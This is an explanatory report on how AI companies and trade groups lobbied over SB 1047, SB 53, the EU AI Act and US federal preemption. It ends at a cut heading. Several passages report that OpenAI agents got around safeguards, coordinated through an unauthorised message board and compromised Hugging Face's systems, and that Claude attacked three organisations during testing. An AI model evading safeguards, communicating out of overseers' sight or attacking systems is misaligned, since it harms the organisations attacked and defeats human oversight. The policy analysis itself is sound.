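Some people inside the companies disagreed with their employers' policy staff. On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a statement asking Newsom to sign the bill. They thought that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons or help attackers damage critical infrastructure, and that companies could feasibly test for these dangers.

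Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had already replied to Kwon in an open letter in August. They had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. They pointed out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for regulation and was now opposing an actual bill. OpenAI responded that they had mischaracterised its position.

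Kokotajlo also told reporters that Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without the required internal approval. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it. The example supports outside oversight in general, but it is weaker evidence for this bill, since no company had trained a model above the 10^26 threshold by 2022.

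### How good were the objections?

The bill's effect on open models was a serious problem. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the model. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) shared the bill's aims but feared it would harm open-source developers. They were hardly a front for big technology companies, since EleutherAI is a small non-profit research group.

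The bill's supporters had a partial answer, because the shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, and the developer was responsible only if its model caused or materially enabled the harm. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning took on duties of their own, but the original developer was still answerable for cheaper modifications by strangers. A company like Meta would have had to consider whether a model that anybody could alter posed an unreasonable risk, and it might have concluded that it should not publish the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model. Supporters thought that result was sensible, but start-ups that build on free models would have been worse off.

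Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 became law, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill's defeat did not protect the American lead, because Chinese open models pulled ahead anyway.

The complaint about start-ups was weaker. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold each year, so the threshold would soon cover small companies, much as export limits on 1990s supercomputers would now cover a smartphone. That would be a good argument against a threshold based only on the number of operations, but SB 1047 also required a computing cost of $100 million for each model. The firm replied that early-stage start-ups routinely exceed that figure. Its evidence, however, was that many had raised more than $100 million from investors,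 not that they had spent that much on computing for one model.

Critics also called the duties vague. Andreessen Horowitz noted that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out misuse. It compared developers to an engine maker required to guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car with the engine.

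The bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and courts routinely apply that standard to new products. Dempsey's letter also contains a good reply to the engine comparison, even though he was asking for a weaker bill. A laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using the laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help, and so has a duty to look into such uses. Still, there was little agreement in 2024 about what a careful developer would do, and companies would have had to spend money on lawyers before the courts settled it. The big developers were poorly placed to make this objection, because many of them had promised governments to run similar tests voluntarily.

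The argument for leaving regulation to Congress had respectable support. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote against the bill, and Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto it. National rules would have been better than rules in one state, but the choice in August 2024 was between a state law and no binding law. Kwon relied heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI, even though the Republican Party had promised in July to repeal it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress had passed no frontier safety law when California took up the subject again that year.

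### The veto

The reasons Newsom (2024) gave in his veto message only partly matched the lobbyists' arguments. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of their actual risks. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it imposed strict standards on large systems even when they performed basic tasks, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do.

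But he rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that California might well need to act alone, especially if Congress did nothing, and that it could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting people.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, Senator Scott Wiener expressed irritation that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that the governor's office could have raised these points while there was time to amend the bill.

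Newsom was right that a cheap model could be dangerous, and the $100 million floor would have kept the state from covering one, however the agency changed the computing threshold. But that is a stronger reason to extend the bill than to have no bill. His point about high-risk settings suits a system that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, but it fits catastrophic misuse poorly, because someone who wants help with a weapon can use an ordinary chatbot. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, also thought that Newsom had made the bill sound more onerous than it was, since it mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

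### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener then turned its recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new model, but it does not set a safety standard they must meet. It also sets up a system for reporting serious incidents, protects some whistleblowers and revives CalCompute. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 for regulating by size, but a year later he signed SB 53, which does much the same. It defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations and limits the main duties to developers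 with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Legislators weakened SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill anyway. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators made further changes.

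OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, while the bill was before the legislature. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that this would avoid duplication and that federal bodies could run national security tests that a state could not.

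Lehane was asking for much more than letting a company file one set of paperwork, for which there is a fair case. Both the European code and the federal agreements were voluntary, so a company could have met its duties under Californian law by signing a document. California would have had little say if the company or the other government later changed its mind. SB 53 contains a far more limited version, which lets the state's emergency office accept equivalent federal rules for incident reports.

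Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. Like OpenAI, it would have preferred a federal law, but it argued that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. The company had good reason to be pleased with SB 53, which gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, as Dempsey had requested in 2024. The bill also leaves out contractors and the checks on cloud customers, both of which he had wanted removed.

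SB 53 also leaves out the liability that Dempsey had put at the centre of his proposal. Amodei had warned Newsom in 2024 that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 adds modest fines for companies that break their own published frameworks, but a company can easily avoid them by publishing a weak framework. Anthropic's support still helped the bill, though the company was backing weaker requirements than it had thought necessary a year earlier.

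A 2026 incident helps show what the narrower law, SB 53, misses. According to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, OpenAI agents got around safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and compromised Hugging Face's systems. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. For a loss of control, SB 53 requires a report only if somebody dies or is injured, though it separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Wiener and the lawmakers behind similar laws in New York and Illinois responded by asking companies for an independently verified agreement to slow down, which neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have required.

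The table sets out what the public lost and gained between the bill that Newsom vetoed and the law he signed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Effect for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Most duties from January 2025, audits and penalties for harm from January 2026 | January 2026 | A year's delay for most duties, none for penalties |
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing per model | Over 10^26 operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Loses well-funded developers with low revenue, gains cheaper models from large companies |
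| Safety plan | Publish and follow a plan with required contents, and take reasonable care | Publish and follow a plan on set topics, with no required standard | Weaker |
| Report on each new model | No separate public report | Public report at release | Gain |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No such ban | Loss |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required | Loss |
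| Outside audits | Every year | None required | Loss |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Slower for most incidents, faster for the most urgent |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | Narrower |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm | Much smaller, but easier to impose |
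| Liability for catastrophes | State can sue for damages if a developer fails to take reasonable care | Nothing new | Loss |
| Changing the computing threshold | A state agency, with the board's approval | The legislature, on a state department's advice | Slower to adapt |

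## What did they do to the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models?

Unlike SB 1047, the EU's AI Act became law, in August 2024. It puts binding duties on the companies that make the most powerful models. Policy staff had lobbied over those duties since 2022, and the final duties were narrower than the ones the European Parliament had voted for. American companies cared about the result because the Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

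The European Commission drafts EU laws. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each amend the draft and then negotiate a final text, mostly in private. A company that fails to persuade one of the three can therefore try another.

### Maker or user?

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, sorted AI systems by what people used them for. Anyone supplying a system for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants or assessing students, would have to manage its risks, document it and provide for human oversight. General-purpose AI models, which most people then called foundation models, did not fit this scheme, because one customer may use a model to write poems and another customer may use the same model to rank job applicants.

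Suppose a small firm in Lyon builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model. If the law regulates only high-risk uses, the firm has to show that the tool is safe, and OpenAI has no duties to the regulator for the underlying model. Google, Microsoft and the US government favoured this arrangement. The US government argued that a model's maker often cannot see what customers do with it. In a paper quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), it called risk-management duties for all makers "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible".

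But the firm in Lyon cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, so it may be unable to fix a fault it finds. Some dangers, such as a chatbot helping a stranger write malicious software, are also unrelated to the listed high-risk uses. Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) recommended that makers and the companies adapting their models share the duties, which is the most sensible answer, since each controls part of the risk. That still leaves open how much the maker should have to do, which was the subject of most of the lobbying.

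### OpenAI's requests in 2022

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, five months before the company released ChatGPT. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page White Paper with proposed amendments. Perrigo obtained the record and the White Paper through freedom of information requests, and compared what OpenAI asked for with later drafts of the law in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), an investigation for TIME.

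The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 was only its position for the negotiations, although Perrigo described it as final. The table compares the requests with the law that the EU adopted a year later.

| OpenAI's request | Result in the 2024 law |
|---|---|
| Exempt a general-purpose system from the high-risk rules if its maker forbids high-risk uses, regularly assesses possible misuse and takes reasonable steps against it | General-purpose models are not high-risk by default, and their makers have separate duties |
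| Drop a clause that would make a system high-risk if its text could pass for human writing | Dropped, with rules on labelling AI-generated content instead |
| Allow safety updates without a new conformity assessment | No general exemption for safety updates |
| Limit the education and hiring categories to systems with a material effect on people's prospects | Largely granted, through an exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions |

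Some of these suggestions were good. A draft from the French government, which then chaired the Council, would have exempted makers who ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had "sufficient reasons" to think that somebody might misuse the system. OpenAI pointed out that a company could keep this exemption by not looking for misuse, and proposed a version that would have rewarded companies for looking. It also made sense to let a company fix a dangerous fault quickly, and the White Paper proposed that the company reverse the change if it caused harm.

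OpenAI's version was flawed because it did not provide for anyone outside the company to check the assessments. A maker could escape the high-risk rules by forbidding some uses and judging its own precautions reasonable. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the campaign group Access Now, summed up the White Paper as "trust us to self-regulate".

OpenAI told TIME that it had sent the White Paper at the request of EU policymakers, that the draft law had since changed substantially, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. It also said it had supported creating a separate category for foundation models, so by 2023 it was not resisting every duty on the models' makers.

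TIME contrasted this lobbying with Sam Altman's public calls for regulation during a world tour in 2023. The contrast is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it seems, because OpenAI made its documented requests months before the tour, when ChatGPT had not yet made the company famous. Altman's conduct on the tour is better evidence. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he later said it had no plans to leave.

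Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who reviewed the White Paper for TIME, concluded that "they got what they asked for". That is mostly true, but it does not show that OpenAI's lobbying caused the result, since larger companies with more lobbyists had wanted the same thing. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) observes that ChatGPT's success surprised legislators. Parliament wrote its rules for foundation models after that. OpenAI's influence is most plausible in the exemption for minor uses in hiring and education, where Leufer thought the new wording "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

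### The push for self-regulation in 2023

Parliament's June 2023 text would have required the makers of foundation models to assess risks, prevent their models from generating illegal content and disclose their use of copyrighted training data. By autumn, negotiators were close to a deal. On 9 November, Germany, France and Italy came out against regulating foundation models at all, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting with the Council two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three governments' change of position to pressure from national AI companies. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, that he had left the room thinking the chance of success was 10% at most.

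The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper, described in Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms". Both large and small makers would have to make commitments, but Reuters reported that the paper ruled out sanctions, at least at first. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that under this plan the law would cover OpenAI's ChatGPT app, but not GPT-4, the model that powered it.

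Two start-ups had lobbied hard for this result. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, collected the evidence with partner organisations in France and Germany. The French start-up Mistral, founded in April 2023, had only 22 employees, but it met the head of the Commission's digital department within about two months. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a co-founder who had been France's digital minister until 2022. He helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Mistral and another start-up, Dust, also attended a dinner with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next.

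The German start-up Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat. LobbyControl obtained the company's lobbying papers, which argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI models, not the models themselves. The joint paper made the same argument.

Large American companies were lobbying too. The chief executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI travelled to Europe to meet senior politicians. In 2023, 78% of the meetings that top Commission officials held about AI were with corporate interests. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) accused these companies of trying to limit the rules on foundation models with the help of major EU governments. But the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in the negotiations saw the American companies ease off towards the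 end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work".

In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in the company. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The timing was awkward for Mistral, which had argued for European independence, but it does not prove that the two companies had coordinated their lobbying. Mistral had many reasons of its own to oppose the rules.

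The evidence of influence is stronger here than for OpenAI in 2022. Aleph Alpha's papers match the German government's position, and Polu said openly that lobbying the president had worked. But the governments were not hard to persuade. In April 2023, an internal memo at Germany's economy ministry had recommended that the ministry make itself "visible" in AI because the press was covering the subject so heavily.

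### Were the European opponents right?

Their main worry was competition. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were trying to catch up with American companies that had far more money and staff, and small companies have a harder time absorbing the cost of complying with a complicated law. European governments also had a legitimate interest in not depending on a few foreign suppliers for an important technology. Huang, a reporter for The Information, wrote that France, Germany and Italy claimed the proposed rules would slow European developers without making AI safer.

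That last claim had some basis. As with SB 1047, the lack of agreed safety tests was a real difficulty. Regulating uses also has an advantage, because officials already know how to judge whether a medical device or a hiring process is acceptable.

But Voss replied that even a minimum standard for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and sharing information, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". The competition argument also supports regulation, because a European firm that builds products on an American model is worse off if the model's maker owes it no information and the firm has to answer for the model's faults. Legislators could protect small developers without exempting OpenAI and Google by putting the heavier duties only on the largest models.

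As a minister in 2022, Cédric O had said "we need more regulation", even if that made Europe's rules different from America's. He may have changed his mind because France now had a promising AI company to protect, but he was also one of that company's founders.

### What the law requires

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after a 36-hour session. They rejected pure self-regulation and divided general-purpose models into two groups.

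Makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* page says the company publishes training-data summaries for its models.

Models with "systemic risk" carry heavier duties, and open-source models in this group get no exemption. The law presumes that a model belongs to it if its maker used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The Commission can add other models, for example because they have many business users. Deutsch (2023), in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*, reported that experts knew of only one model above the threshold at the time, GPT-4, but developers have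 since trained much larger ones. The maker of such a model must also:

- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity

The companies had won substantial concessions. They no longer had to assess the risks of models below the threshold, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that negotiators had deleted most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis praised "significant improvements on the finish line". A Spanish minister involved in the talks thought Mistral would probably escape the general-purpose rules for the time being because it was still in a research phase.

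For catastrophic risks, though, the loss was smaller than the campaigners suggested. The most powerful models were the most likely to cause a catastrophe, and their makers still had to test them and reduce the dangers, despite opposition from the three governments and the start-ups.

### The code of practice

The Act says little about how a company should assess a systemic risk, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a more detailed code of practice after consulting companies, academics and campaign groups. This gave company policy staff a second chance to influence duties they had failed to remove from the Act. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses has to show this in some other way.

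In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* that large technology companies had used their closer access to the process to weaken the code. Kroet (2025) reported these findings in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* and added that the US government's mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code. Model makers needed to be closely involved because they would have to carry out the tests and knew most about them, so their access alone does not show that they made the code worse.

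The Commission published the final code in July 2025. Signatories with systemic-risk models agree to assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. They also agree to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. These commitments are substantial and in some respects more detailed than SB 1047's. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

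Lobbyists soon found a use for the code elsewhere, as in Lehane's letter to Newsom a month later.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, including the AI Act. According to a summary from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the proposals with large technology companies' lobbying positions and concluded that the companies had shaped the proposals "article by article".

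European manufacturers complained that the AI Act duplicated existing product safety laws. Siemens wanted the reforms to end this "double regulation", and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, backed looser rules for industrial AI. Parliament's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, objected in IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that moving everything into product laws would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". The final compromise moved machinery out of most of the Act's high-risk rules but kept other products under them.

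The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Their biggest concession was to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reason that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This was a real problem, because companies would have had to prove compliance without knowing the benchmarks. Legislators also tightened the Act in places, adding bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

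The duties on makers of general-purpose models hardly changed. They had applied since August 2025, and the law firm Cooley lists them among the rules the omnibus left on their original schedule. One small amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission can still assess a code as adequate, and companies can still rely on the code. The regulation's preamble plays down the change on the grounds that such codes have "limited legal effect" anyway.

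In other respects the omnibus strengthened supervision. The AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees general-purpose models, became the main supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying model. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

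The outcome is nearly the reverse of what the three governments argued for in 2023, which was to regulate uses of AI and leave the models to voluntary codes. At the end of 2026, model makers have binding duties, while a company that uses a model to screen job applicants has another year before the high-risk rules apply.

### The first enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine its maker up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

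OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in over the summer, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. In October, the Commission asked both companies for information. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of the rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies.

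If the 2023 joint paper had become law, the Commission would probably have had no power to fine either company. It may still have trouble doing so, because the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such research. If they are right, Europe's rules have a gap that SB 1047 would have avoided by imposing duties before training.

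## What did they do to override state AI laws through Congress and the White House?

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. Its binding rules on frontier models come from the states, mainly California, New York and Illinois. Since 2025, technology companies and their trade associations have pressed the federal government to preempt those rules and many other state AI laws. Congress has so far refused, and the leading House bill has moved away from what the industry wanted. President Trump has tried to override the state laws by executive order.

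### How preemption can weaken a law without repealing it

A preempted law stays on the state's books, but the state can no longer enforce it, even if no state legislator votes to repeal it. How much the public loses depends on what Congress puts in the law's place.

Suppose a state requires large developers to hire an outside auditor twice a year to check whether they are following their own safety plans. A developer can't audit a model for one state only, so people in the other 49 benefit too. Congress could then do one of these things:

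- Ban state rules on AI developers and pass none of its own. The developer can dismiss the auditor.
- Set a federal ceiling, a standard that states may not exceed. If the ceiling only requires the developer to publish a safety plan, the audits end and nobody outside the company checks whether it follows the plan. Members of Congress can still say they voted for a safety law.
- Set a federal floor, a minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in force. If the floor is one audit a year, the state keeps its second audit.

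The table counts the audits that the developer would face each year, assuming that one audit can satisfy both federal and state law.

| What Congress does | If one state requires two audits | If no state requires any |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| Bans state rules and adds none | 0 | 0 |
| Sets a ceiling of a published plan | 0 | 0 |
| Sets a ceiling of one audit | 1 | 1 |
| Sets a floor of one audit | 2 | 1 |

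A lobbyist who asks for preemption isn't always asking for less oversight. A federal law that requires one audit and bars states from requiring more weakens oversight if some state already requires two, but strengthens it if no state would have required any. The effect depends on the proposed federal rule and on what states would have done later, because preemption also stops them from responding to new dangers.

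### The ten-year moratorium

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. In May House Republicans went further, adding a clause to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The clause contained no federal safety standard, so the developer in the example would have faced no audits until 2035 unless Congress passed another law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the clause in the New York Times because he thought AI was changing too fast for such a blunt measure.

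The Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin understates support for preemption, because a last-minute compromise had just collapsed and even Senator Ted Cruz, who had pushed hardest for the moratorium, voted to drop it.

The moratorium's supporters then looked for another bill to attach it to. On 26 November, opponents in Congress wrote to the leaders of both parties, objecting to any attempt to revive it in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Congress passed the defence bill without the moratorium.

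### The White House acts alone

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote in response that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right about the basic rule, because preemption normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The audit law in the example would therefore survive the order unless a court struck it down.

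But a state may weaken its own law to avoid a lawsuit or keep its funding. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced it with a law that mainly requires giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but legislators had already amended the law once, so they may have been ready to weaken it anyway.

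In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, the president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, welcomed the framework's emphasis on American leadership and warned that overly restrictive rules might invite legal challenge. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

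The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, joined the effort on 1 July by asking for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. Even if EPIC is right, companies could quote the statement when they challenge a state in court.

### The bargain in the House

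In a draft bill of 4 June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed blocking state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. As a concession to the states' defenders, the bill would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

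Accounts of the draft's effect on state safety laws differed. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override the laws in California, New York and Illinois. But Trahan's office had written that the draft would "federalize" those laws, and Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish between federalizing laws and preempting them. The draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

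Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who leads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. In Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, described the draft as "an incredibly broad preemption regime". The Office of Lori Trahan (2026) defended it in a public document. State attorneys general would have shared the power to enforce the federal standard. That is a real safeguard against a passive federal government, but it would not let a state respond to a danger that the standard had missed.

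The sponsors rewrote the draft in seven weeks and introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. As the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains, the duties increase with the size of the company:

- All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents.
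- Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and pass an independent audit every year. A developer is large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.
- Very large developers must also hire a federally licensed verifier to assess continuously whether their precautions are good enough. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

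The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, states could not impose new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules on the use of AI and their protections for children.

For the developer in the example, this meant at most one audit a year. California's SB 53 requires no audits, so by that measure the bill was stricter than the state law it would have replaced. In *What They’re Saying*, from the Office of Lori Trahan, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, now backed the bill, according to a later release from her office.

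The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute supports the bill but asked that no state law lapse until its federal replacement was ready. A gap is plausible because the bill gives a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and agencies often miss such deadlines. During the gap, a developer could face no audit from either the state or the federal government. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and pointed out that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations.

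In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, sought to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he pressed for a committee vote in September.

On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a summary of an updated bill that switches to floor preemption. The bill would leave in place state laws that protect people more than it does and override weaker ones. The example state would keep both its audits. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that Trahan had not yet released the full text. The wording matters because somebody has to decide which law is "more protective" if, for example, a state requires two audits by auditors the company picks and the federal law requires one by an auditor who must meet stricter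 independence rules. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

### What the trade associations did

CCIA worked on preemption in Washington while opposing bills in the states. Its chief economist estimated, using the association's own assumptions about AI adoption, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. In Connecticut, CCIA testified against a broad AI bill, SB 5, in March 2026. After the bill passed, Kyle Sepe, the association's state policy manager, wrote to Governor Ned Lamont on 7 May asking for a veto. He warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment", much as Ruth did in her letter. Lamont signed the bill.

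Another association, the Information Technology Industry Council, praised the June draft and said it looked forward to working with Congress on "preemptive federal AI legislation". Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the council and its member companies were also lobbying to limit developers' liability and make safety standards voluntary.

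The council's non-profit arm, the ITI Institute, had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, in late May for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. The aides met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. The group included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI, and the legislative directors of two Democrats who co-chair their party's AI task force. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft four days after the aides returned.

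Despite the timing, the draft probably did not result from the trip. At 269 pages, it was too long to have been written in four days, and it included compulsory audits, which an industry seeking voluntary standards is unlikely to have requested. The trip is better evidence of the industry's access to aides who will advise on amendments. They spent three days, at the industry's expense, with companies that want preemption, and a group like EPIC has far less money for such trips.

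### Leading the Future

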